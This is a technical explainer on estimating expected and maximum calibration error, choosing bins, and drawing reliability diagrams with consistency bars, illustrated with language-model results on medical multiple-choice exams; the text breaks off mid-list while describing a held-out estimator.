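Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) each summarize a model's calibration in one number. Computing them requires the model's confidence in each option it selected and whether that option was correct. Both calculations group answers into bins, and the choice of bins can noticeably change the results for the same answers.

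### The population quantity and the binned estimate

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined both measures for yes-or-no predictions. They sorted the predicted probabilities of "yes" into ten bins and compared the mean probability in each bin with the share of its cases where the answer was yes. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that this did not settle exactly how to form the bins or how to handle more than two classes. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and considered only the class with the highest probability. Jiang and colleagues adopted this version for question answering in 2020, and it is still the usual one for exam questions.

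Guo and colleagues first define each measure without reference to any particular test:

ECE = average of |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| over the model's answers

MCE = largest value of |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| for any p

These are population quantities. They describe how the model would do on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A finite test can only estimate them, using bins:

ECE ≈ sum over bins of [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

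MCE ≈ largest |acc(b) − conf(b)| in any bin

Here N is the number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. Papers use the same names for the population quantities and their estimates, but the figures they report for real models are estimates.

A larger test makes the ECE estimate vary less, but the estimate may still differ from the population value because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58 and gets them all right. With ten equal bins, they all fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where mean confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With 20 equal bins, the wrong and right answers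 fall into separate bins, and the ECE is 0.465.

### The calculation in steps

1. Choose the bin edges before looking at the results.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For every bin that has answers in it, calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two. This is the bin's gap.
5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all answers and add up the products to get the ECE.
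6. Take the largest gap as the MCE.

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, and the bins are 0.2 wide.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
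| 0.8 to 1.0 | 120 | 0.95 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.2075, which is sometimes reported as 20.75 percentage points. The MCE is 0.25, the gap in the top bin. That bin also accounts for 72% of the ECE, because it has the largest gap and most of the answers.

Step 3 uses the mean confidence in the bin, not its midpoint. In the top bin, the midpoint is 0.90 but the mean is 0.95. Using midpoints for every bin would lower the ECE to 0.18.

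#### Why ECE can exceed the overall difference

There is a simpler figure that needs no bins. The model's mean confidence over all 200 answers is 0.8025 and its accuracy is 0.60, a difference of 0.2025. This is slightly less than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other three. In the overall difference, the 0.0025 from the lowest bin counts against the rest:

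0.0150 + 0.0400 + 0.1500 − 0.0025 = 0.2025

ECE uses absolute gaps, so it adds the 0.0025 instead. It is never smaller than the absolute overall difference, and the two are equal when every gap has the same sign.

Comparing ECE with mean confidence minus accuracy shows whether a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, which ECE alone does not. In Mariya's results for Qwen and Jais, the two figures match to within 0.001 in both languages. Both models must therefore have been overconfident in nearly every bin that contributed much to the ECE, and different binning would hardly have changed their ECEs.

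### What each measure is for

If the lowest bin held two answers instead of ten, both wrong and with the same mean confidence of 0.35, its gap would be 0.35 and the MCE would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. The ECE would rise only to about 0.217, because the bin would contain just two of the 192 answers.

With so few answers, the MCE depends heavily on chance. If the model had got one of the two right, the bin's gap would have been 0.15 and the MCE would have stayed at 0.25. If it had got both right, the MCE would have been 0.65. The ECE would have been between 0.215 and 0.220 in all three cases.

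ECE and MCE can differ just as much in real results. Guo and colleagues tested several corrections on an image classifier. The one proposed by Naeini and colleagues reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.54 percentage points, the lowest of any method tested on that network, but the MCE was 72.64 points. The bin with that gap must have contained less than 1% of the images, or the ECE would have been higher. Guo and colleagues comment that MCE seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and is less suited to small test sets.

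ECE is useful for comparing models or corrections by how far confidence is from accuracy for a typical answer. It can be low even when a few answers are badly miscalibrated. MCE is meant for high-risk uses, where a large error at any level of confidence would be unacceptable. Reports of MCE need to include the worst bin's confidence range and number of answers, since an MCE of 0.35 calls for more data if the bin holds two answers and for a correction if it holds 200. Someone who plans to leave answers with confidence above 0.9 unchecked should look directly at the gap between confidence and accuracy in that range, because neither ECE nor MCE measures it separately.

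### How many bins

There is no agreed number of bins. Naeini and colleagues used 10, and Guo and colleagues used 15. On MedMCQA, *SupportCal* and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both use 10. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical image classifiers, uses 20.

Some of these bins are always empty. Confidence is the largest of K option probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be lower than their average, 1/K. With four options the minimum is 0.25, so if there are ten equal bins from 0 to 1, no answers fall in the lowest two, and only the upper half of the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 can contain any. This is also why the example has four bins of width 0.2 and not five. On PubMedQA, with three options, the minimum is 0.33. The limit doesn't apply to a confidence that the model states in words,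 or to a letter's probability before rescaling.

Splitting a bin in two can raise the ECE and MCE but can't lower them. Suppose the 120 answers in the example's top bin consist of 20 with a mean confidence of 0.85, of which 18 are correct, and 100 with a mean confidence of 0.97, of which 66 are correct. Splitting the bin at 0.9 separates a small underconfident group (gap 0.05) from a large overconfident one (gap 0.31). The ECE rises from 0.2075 to 0.2175 and the MCE from 0.25 to 0.31. Using more bins can reveal such differences, but each bin then has fewer answers, so its accuracy is more subject to chance.

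A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with other bins, since a result that holds with 10 bins but not with 15 deserves little trust. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify clinical conditions, recomputed its ECEs with 5, 15, 20 and 50 bins. The overall ECE changed moderately, but calibration remained much worse for patients who had a condition than for those who didn't. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a correction for language models under several binning schemes and under SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a smoothed curve. By every measure, the corrected models had lower calibration error than the original instruction-tuned ones.

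### Equal width or equal count

Equal-width bins work poorly when a model is nearly always confident. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins then contribute most of the ECE. For example, Qwen gave more than two thirds of Mariya's English questions a confidence above 0.99, so all of those answers would fall in the top bin of any common equal-width scheme.

The alternative is to sort the answers by confidence and put the same number in each bin. The resulting measure is usually called adaptive or equal-mass calibration error. The table below shows how five bins of 40 might look for the 200 questions. The first two rows follow from the earlier table, and the other three divide its top bin using invented numbers that are consistent with it.

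| Answers, from lowest confidence | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 0.4625 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.0625 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 81 to 120 | 0.89 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 121 to 160 | 0.97 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 161 to 200 | 0.99 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Because each bin holds the same number of answers, the adaptive error is the average gap, 0.2025. The MCE is 0.27. The new bins divide the region above 0.8 more finely, and no gap depends on only ten answers. But the lowest bin now covers everything up to 0.6, which hides the underconfidence below 0.4. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that equal-count bins become very wide where answers are scarce.

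Equal-count bins made comparisons more stable in their experiments. They ranked several corrections for an image classifier by calibration error, using between 10 and 50 bins, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also reports that equal-count bins give less biased estimates but may all fall within one part of the confidence range.

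Different calibration metrics can give very different results on medical questions. For GPT-4o on MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 21.2 percentage points, an adaptive error of 27.6 and an MCE of 35.2. The difference between the first two is surprisingly large, because if GPT-4o was overconfident at every level, both should equal its mean confidence minus its accuracy, whatever the bins. Tied values may explain the difference. When many answers have a confidence of exactly 1.00, software may be unable to put the same number of answers in each bin, and an unweighted average over the bins then no longer counts every answer equally. Weighting each bin's gap by the number of answers in it avoids this.

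The word "adaptive" also has more than one meaning. Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error (ACE) covers the probabilities of all options, not just the selected one, so a paper needs to specify which probabilities it binned.

### Edges, empty bins and small bins

An answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8 could belong to the bin below or the bin above. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, so 0.8 goes into the lower one. The choice of edge rarely matters for option probabilities, which have many decimal places, but it matters for round numbers. If a model states its confidence in multiples of five, bins that include their upper edge group 85% with 90%, while bins that include their lower edge group 80% with 85%. Under the lower-edge rule, the top bin must also include 1.0, or answers with that confidence will have no bin.

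Confidence from repeated runs is similarly coarse. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the share of eight sampled answers that agree, so every confidence is a multiple of 1/8. Ten equal-width bins put each of the eight possible values in a separate bin. With ten runs, every possible value would fall on a bin edge, where rounding errors can move it into the wrong bin. With so few possible values, giving each its own bin is simpler.

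Empty bins have no accuracy, so a program should skip them. Recording their accuracy as 0 and their confidence as the bin's midpoint would create false gaps. These gaps can't affect ECE, where empty bins have no weight, but they can determine the MCE. Round MCE values are therefore suspicious. Luo and colleagues report a corrected MCE of exactly 10.000 points for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with no variation between runs. Real answers would be unlikely to produce this value three times, and the software's handling of certain bins may be responsible.

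Equal-count bins are one way to avoid empty bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 of them for both ECE and MCE because equal-width bins tended to be empty at high confidence. With equal-width bins, a researcher can set a minimum number of answers for a bin to count towards the MCE. A minimum of ten would exclude the two-answer bin in the example and return the MCE to 0.25. The two answers should still count towards the ECE. The researcher has to set the minimum before seeing the gaps, because setting it afterwards would make it possible to exclude a bin for having an inconvenient gap.

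### Pooling different groups of questions

Gaps can also cancel between subjects. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to 50 cardiology answers, of which 45 are correct, and to 50 paediatrics answers, of which 35 are correct. The pooled answers have an accuracy of 0.8 and an ECE of zero, although each subject alone has an ECE of 0.10. To prevent this cancellation, the oral cancer study computes calibration for each held-out group of images and then averages. Luo and colleagues similarly report averages over the 57 subjects of MMLU. An average of subject ECEs is not comparable with one ECE for the pooled questions, and it is usually higher, partly because each subject has few questions.

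### The options the model didn't select

All the figures so far use only the selected option. Classwise ECE covers the others as well. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, compute it by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction, binning the probabilities of that class over all questions, and averaging the results:

classwise ECE = (1/K) × sum over classes k and bins b of [n(b,k) / N] × |freq(b,k) − prob(b,k)|

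Here n(b,k) is the number of questions on which the probability of class k falls into bin b, freq(b,k) is the fraction of those questions on which class k was correct, and prob(b,k) is the mean predicted probability of class k on those questions. Nixon and colleagues call the same measure static calibration error.

Selected-option ECE can be low even when classwise ECE is high. After a correction, Kull and colleagues' image classifier had nearly calibrated confidence, but its probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin. Errors in the opposite direction for other classes hid the problem when only the selected class's probability was evaluated.

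In image classification, a class such as "cat" has a fixed meaning, but on most medical exams the classes would be the letters A to D, whose meaning changes with each question. C is an artery in the thyroid question and could be an antibiotic in the next. If the options are in random order, a difference between the errors for A and C reflects the model's preference for certain letters, not a weakness in any area of medicine. Classwise ECE over letters can help detect such a preference, but the prediction counts described earlier show it more directly. PubMedQA is an exception, because "yes", "no" and "maybe" mean the same thing in every question.

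When the options are shuffled, it is better to ignore the letters and pool all the option probabilities. The thyroid question would contribute four predictions (0.06, 0.16, 0.74 and 0.04), and only the option given 0.74 was correct. Two hundred questions would give 800 predictions, but these would not be independent, because the four probabilities for each question must add up to 1. Most will be close to zero, and their small gaps can make the average gap look reassuringly small, so it helps to report the gaps for higher probabilities separately.

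*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used program for static calibration error pools the classes instead of treating them separately. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose options with a probability of 0.4 are right 30% of the time as A and 50% of the time as B, and both cases are equally common. The class-by-class calculation gives a gap of 0.10 for each letter, while the pooled calculation gives no gap.

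## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. It uses the same numbers as ECE and MCE, but also shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Building the diagram

The steps below use the four bins of the 200-question example.

1. Draw a square with mean confidence from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and accuracy from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis.
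2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Accuracy equals mean confidence everywhere on this line.
3. Plot one point for each bin that contains answers. The example gives (0.35, 0.40), (0.50, 0.40), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.95, 0.70).
4. Write the number of answers next to each point, or add a histogram of confidence below the plot.

```
Accuracy
1.0 |                                        .
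0.9 |                                    .
0.8 |                                .
0.7 |                            .         o 120
0.6 |                        .
0.5 |                    .       o 40
0.4 |           10 o .   o 30
0.3 |            .
0.2 |        .
0.1 |    .
0.0 |.
    +-----------------------------------------
    0.0     0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1.0
                 Mean confidence
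```

A bin's gap is the vertical distance from its point to the diagonal. The largest gap, 0.25 in the top bin, is the MCE. The ECE is the average of the four gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so readers need those counts to calculate it from the plot.

Some papers shade the region between the curve and the diagonal. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes the shaded area as the total calibration gap that ECE summarizes. This is only roughly right, because the area weights each gap by the width of its confidence range, while ECE weights it by the number of answers in that range. In the four-bin example, the average gap would be 0.15 if the bins had equal weight, but the ECE is 0.2075.

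### What the shapes indicate

The model is overconfident where the curve is below the diagonal, as in the three upper bins of the example, and underconfident where it is above. Both points for the invented "wrong scale" model from the start would be above the diagonal, at (0.45, 0.90) and (0.30, 0.40).

Many real curves cross the diagonal. The table shows the bins Mariya reports for Qwen on 1,408 English questions, after a one-parameter correction fitted on the other half of the set.

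| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Answers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.287 | 0.368 | 19 | Above |
| 0.358 | 0.322 | 180 | Below |
| 0.452 | 0.361 | 277 | Below |
| 0.549 | 0.471 | 244 | Below |
| 0.652 | 0.621 | 248 | Below |
| 0.752 | 0.749 | 271 | On the line |
| 0.828 | 0.923 | 169 | Above |

The corrected model is still somewhat overconfident in the middle of its range, but its most confident answers are right more often than their confidence implies. A user who checked every answer with confidence below 0.9 would check all of these answers, including the group with 92% accuracy.

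Small models can produce much more erratic curves. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge medical statements as true or false and drew the curves with 20 equal-width bins. Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini were overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Using 20 bins leaves fewer answers for each point, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

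When nearly all answers fall in the top bin, one point represents most of the answers, and the rest of the curve describes a minority of them, however much of the plot it fills. Before correction, more than two thirds of Qwen's English answers were in the top bin.

Points near the diagonal are easy to mistake for success when they cluster near chance. On Arabic questions, 2,422 of the corrected Jais model's 2,464 test answers fell in two bins, with mean confidences of 0.273 and 0.333 and accuracies of 0.243 and 0.350. Both points lie almost on the diagonal, but the model hardly distinguished one question from another. The invented constant model from the start is the extreme case, because its diagram would be a single point exactly on the diagonal.

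A model's stated confidence can also vary widely but have little relation to its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to answer 200 non-medical, four-option questions and give a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. Its reliability diagrams use a smoothed curve instead of bins. The curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was nearly flat, meaning the model's accuracy was about the same whatever confidence it stated. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to the diagonal.

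### Common misreadings

A bin of three answers can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so if a calibrated model gives each answer a confidence of 0.80, the bin's point cannot fall on the diagonal. The model gets all three right 51% of the time, which puts the point 0.20 above the diagonal. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, omits bins with fewer than ten answers. Drawing their points faintly would also work, and would keep readers from assuming that the model never used those confidence ranges.

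*Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting model probabilities, points out that two diagrams without counts can look identical but have very different calibration errors. Suppose the four points in the example stood for 120, 40, 30 and 10 answers instead of 10, 30, 40 and 120. The plot would look the same, but the ECE would be 0.0925, less than half its actual value. Guo and colleagues included confidence histograms in 2017, but most later papers dropped them, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Sizing each marker by its count also solves the problem.

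Mariya's results for Jais on English questions show why the number of answers in each bin matters. After correction, the rightmost point is 0.255 above the diagonal, but it represents only 61 of 1,408 answers. The weighted average gap over all bins is about 0.03.

Many diagrams place points or bars at the centre of each bin instead of at the bin's mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that this can move a calibrated model's points off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width. If every answer in a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 had a confidence of 0.99 and 99% were right, a marker at the bin's centre, 0.9, would make the model look underconfident by 0.09.

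A line connecting the points should break at empty bins. If the two middle bins in the example had no answers, an unbroken line from (0.35, 0.40) to (0.95, 0.70) would pass through (0.65, 0.55), suggesting an accuracy that nobody had measured.

### Consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated model's points stray from the diagonal, because each bin contains a limited number of answers. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (2007), Bröcker and Smith introduced consistency bars, which show how far a point could plausibly stray by chance. They compute the bars by simulating a calibrated model with the same range of confidence values.

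1. From the N observed confidence values, draw N at random, allowing repeats.
2. Mark each drawn answer right or wrong at random, using its confidence as the probability of being right.
3. Sort the simulated answers into the bins and compute each bin's accuracy.
4. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000.
5. For each bin, draw a bar on the diagonal from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated accuracies.

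A shortcut uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of correct answers when every answer in a bin has the same probability of being right. Treating each answer in the example as if it had its bin's mean confidence gives these bars:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Consistency bar | Observed accuracy | Inside the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
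| 0.50 | 30 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 40 | 0.58 to 0.83 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.95 | 120 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.70 | No |

The example therefore gives good evidence that the model is overconfident at confidences above 0.6, but little evidence of whether it is calibrated below that, since the lowest error bar spans accuracies from about 10% to 60%.

The same shortcut applied to Qwen's seven bins puts three points outside their bars, at mean confidences of 0.452, 0.549 and 0.828. The first two are below the diagonal and the last is above it, so the crossing is probably real. The point at 0.287, which is based on 19 answers, is well inside its bar.

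About one in ten points from a calibrated model will fall outside a 90% bar by chance, so one point just outside its bar in a ten-bin diagram is weak evidence of miscalibration. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) uses 99% bars, which make false alarms rarer but real errors harder to detect. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy minus mean confidence, which makes the bars easier to read by turning the diagonal into a horizontal line at zero.

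The usual bars assume that answers are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, found such bars unsuitable for wind power forecasts, where each hour's outcome resembles the next. An exam with several questions about one patient, or many near-duplicates, would raise a similar problem and make the bars too narrow.

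Some diagrams put error bars around the observed accuracies instead. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* uses bars of one standard error. Such bars need care in small bins, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero if, for example, a bin has only three answers and all are right.

### A diagram without a choice of bins

A reliability diagram with consistency bars still requires a choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins and got drastically different diagrams. Equal-count bins can be unstable too, usually because several forecasts share a value at the edge of a bin.

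Their alternative assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It fits the best curve that meets this condition, a technique called isotonic regression, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the answers by confidence, and give each one a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answers with equal confidence start as one group with their average value.
2. Wherever a group has a higher value than the next group, merge the two and give the merged group its overall accuracy.
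3. Continue until the values never decrease from left to right.
4. Plot these values against the original confidences.

Suppose eight answers have the following confidences and results.

| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted accuracy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

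The correct answer at 0.40 comes before two wrong ones, so the algorithm merges all three. It also merges the answers at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The resulting horizontal segments act as bins, but the data determine their edges. On the Niamey data, the method assigned a rain frequency of 12.5% to the leading European weather model's forecasts between about 17% and 38%, and 48.1% to its forecasts between about 40% and 81%.

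The diagram can include consistency bands around the diagonal, which show where a calibrated model's curve would probably lie, or confidence bands around the fitted curve, which show the uncertainty about the actual model's curve. The free R package reliabilitydiag draws both.

In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues' method estimated the true curve more accurately than ordinary binning at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly horizontal. In that case, binning with very few bins did slightly better. A model like Jais, whose accuracy rises only a little with confidence, may be close to that case.

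The assumption of rising accuracy can also hide a real drop. Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.368 in its lowest bin to 0.322 in the next. Applied to those two bins, the algorithm would replace both values with 0.327, which is reasonable because the lowest bin contains only 19 answers. But if a model were truly less accurate at a probability of 0.9 than at 0.8, the diagram would show a flat stretch instead of the drop. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) advises treating such segments as signs of poor calibration.

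Dimitriadis and colleagues also print measures of miscalibration and discrimination on the diagram. Miscalibration is how much the Brier score improves when the fitted values replace the original probabilities. (This replacement can also be used to correct the probabilities.) Discrimination is how much better the fitted values score than a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Two of the Niamey methods had almost equal miscalibration, 0.018 and 0.017, but discrimination of 0.030 and 0.056. Reporting both measures would help identify a cluster near chance, which has low values for each.

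### Reading the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 diagram

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) includes a well-known reliability diagram comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on two sets of official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, with 2,173 and 376 questions. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, and a large bonus on the logits of the valid letters steered the models away from other tokens. The horizontal axis shows the mean probability of the selected letter, and the vertical axis shows accuracy.

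At a mean confidence of 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time, so its point is about 0.03 below the diagonal. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, which puts its point about 0.41 below. A well-calibrated model with a confidence of 0.96 would make about four errors in 100 answers, whereas GPT-4 made seven and GPT-3.5 made 45.

GPT-3.5's overall accuracy was between 49% and 59%, depending on the question set and whether the prompt included solved examples. Its answers at 0.96 confidence were therefore about as accurate as its answers in general, so the high confidence was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. GPT-4's overall accuracy was between 84% and 87%, and its answers at 0.96 were clearly more accurate than that.

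Nori and colleagues don't state in their text how many answers are behind each point. The number matters much more for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. With about 115 answers, GPT-4's gap of 0.03 would be at the edge of a 90% consistency bar, so with fewer answers, GPT-4 could still have been calibrated at this level. For GPT-3.5, even 20 answers would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for its gap, because the bar would run from 0.90 to 1.00.

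The diagram also pools different kinds of question. About 14% referred to images that the models couldn't see, and GPT-4 was less accurate on these. Its confidence may have been too high on the image questions and about right on the others, or the gap between confidence and accuracy may have been similar for both.

Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differed in more than size, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI has since replaced both models with several newer generations, so the diagram is not evidence about current models.

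## Judging how far the measured error can be trusted

A measured ECE tends to be too high when the test is small and the model is well calibrated, and too low when the bins are wide. Mistakes in the answer key add an error that a larger test doesn't remove. ECE also doesn't show whether the probabilities help identify the model's wrong answers, so it should be reported with other measures.

### Why a calibrated model still shows an error

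Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 200 questions, each with a confidence very close to 0.7, and the answers are split into ten equal-count bins of 20. On average, a bin will contain 14 correct answers, but by chance one may contain 12 and another 17. ECE uses absolute gaps, so the shortfall of 0.10 and the excess of 0.15 both raise the ECE instead of cancelling.

The size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. The standard deviation of one bin's accuracy is

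sd = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.7 × 0.3 / 20] = 0.102

For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in each bin is therefore about 0.08. All bins have the same weight, so the expected ECE is also 0.08, although the true error is zero. With 2,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.032 and the expected ECE to 0.026. For N questions in B equal-count bins, the general formula is

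expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ 0.80 × √[p(1 − p) × B / N]

Halving this figure takes four times as many questions. Doubling the number of bins raises it by about 40%.

Chance inflates maximum calibration error (MCE) more than expected calibration error (ECE), because MCE is the largest gap in any bin. With ten bins, the largest gap due to chance alone averages about 0.19 for 200 questions and 0.06 for 2,000.

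The bias shrinks as the true error grows. The table keeps accuracy at 0.7 and raises the confidence.

| Confidence | True error | Average ECE, 200 questions | Average ECE, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.052 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

When the true gap between a bin's accuracy and confidence is much larger than its standard deviation, chance sometimes raises the measured gap and sometimes lowers it, so the average is correct. The measured gap is biased only when chance can move accuracy to the other side of the confidence.

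This makes a correction look slightly less effective than it is, because the ECE measured before it is nearly unbiased and the ECE measured after it is inflated. Qwen's seven bins after correction, listed earlier, give an ECE of 0.055 on 1,408 English questions. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have a measured ECE of about 0.025 on average. Some real error therefore remains, but probably less than 0.055.

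### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Wide bins have the opposite effect, because they let gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls this problem binning bias and the previous one statistical bias. An invented model shows how they interact. Its confidence is again about 0.7, but in each of ten bins it is 0.06 too low for half the answers and 0.06 too high for the other half. The true error is therefore 0.06, but the gaps cancel within each bin. Twenty bins would separate the halves.

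| Questions | Average ECE, ten bins | Average ECE, twenty bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.060 |

With ten bins, more data eventually makes the estimate worse. The estimate from 200 questions is close to the true error only because sampling noise raises it about as much as binning lowers it. Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated data with a known calibration error and likewise found that binned expected calibration error (ECE) could be too high or too low, and that adding bins didn't always help.

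### Intervals and better estimates

#### Bootstrap intervals

The usual way to show uncertainty is the bootstrap. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contains, and then recomputes the ECE. It does this hundreds of times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. With 500 repetitions, Mariya obtained an interval of 0.367 to 0.407 around Qwen's raw ECE of 0.386 on English questions. That interval is believable because Qwen's ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, and the bootstrap works well for differences between averages.

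The bootstrap fails for a nearly calibrated model. Each redrawn sample carries over the chance gaps in the original sample and adds new ones. For the calibrated model with 200 questions, the original ECE averages 0.08 and the redrawn ones average about 0.115, so the interval almost never includes the true value, zero. The underlying problem is the absolute value in ECE, which has a sharp corner at zero. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) notes that calibration error is not differentiable there and develops large-sample intervals that account for this.

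A bootstrap interval does not account for the choice of bins, prompt or answer key, because these stay the same in every draw. If several questions describe the same patient, the program has to draw them as a group, or the interval will be too narrow.

#### Subtracting the expected noise

The chance part of a squared gap is easier to remove than that of an absolute gap, because its expected size is simply the variance of the bin's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, subtract an estimate of that variance from each bin:

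debiased squared error = sum over bins of [n(b) / N] × {[acc(b) − conf(b)]² − acc(b)[1 − acc(b)] / [n(b) − 1]}

In the earlier 200-question example with four bins, the square root of the uncorrected sum is 0.217. Subtracting the variance before taking the root reduces this to 0.205. These figures are not comparable with the ECE of 0.2075, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For a perfectly calibrated model, the debiased sum averages zero and is often negative.

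On a collection of small photographs, Kumar and colleagues found the debiased estimate much closer to the true error than the uncorrected one. They also used both estimates to choose how many bins a correction method could have while keeping its calibration error below 1.5%. They could use 100 bins with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the uncorrected one, and the mean squared error was 13% higher with 15 bins.

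The method assumes that a model produces a limited set of confidence values, each with its own bin. But option probabilities vary continuously, so gaps between confidence and accuracy can still cancel within a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds intervals for the squared error from a similar estimate, whose distribution approaches a normal curve as the sample grows.

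#### Choosing bins from the data, or doing without them

Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins from the data. They add equal-count bins until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then keep the largest number for which it didn't fall. In the 200-question example, accuracy never falls across the five equal-count bins, so the rule would try six next. Like isotonic regression, the rule assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it would choose too few bins for a model whose accuracy did fall.

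Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth calibration error replaces bins with a moving average. Each answer's residual is 1 minus its confidence if it is right and 0 minus its confidence if it is wrong. The method averages the residuals of answers with similar confidence, giving closer neighbours more weight, and then takes the average absolute size of the smoothed values. It sets the smoothing width automatically, so nobody can choose a width to make the error look smaller. But overconfidence and underconfidence that alternate within that width still cancel, and the result is a slightly different quantity from ECE.

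#### Measuring on held-out answers

ECE uses the same answers to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it counts chance differences as error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps.

1. Split the answers into five parts.
2. On four of the parts, fit a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence.
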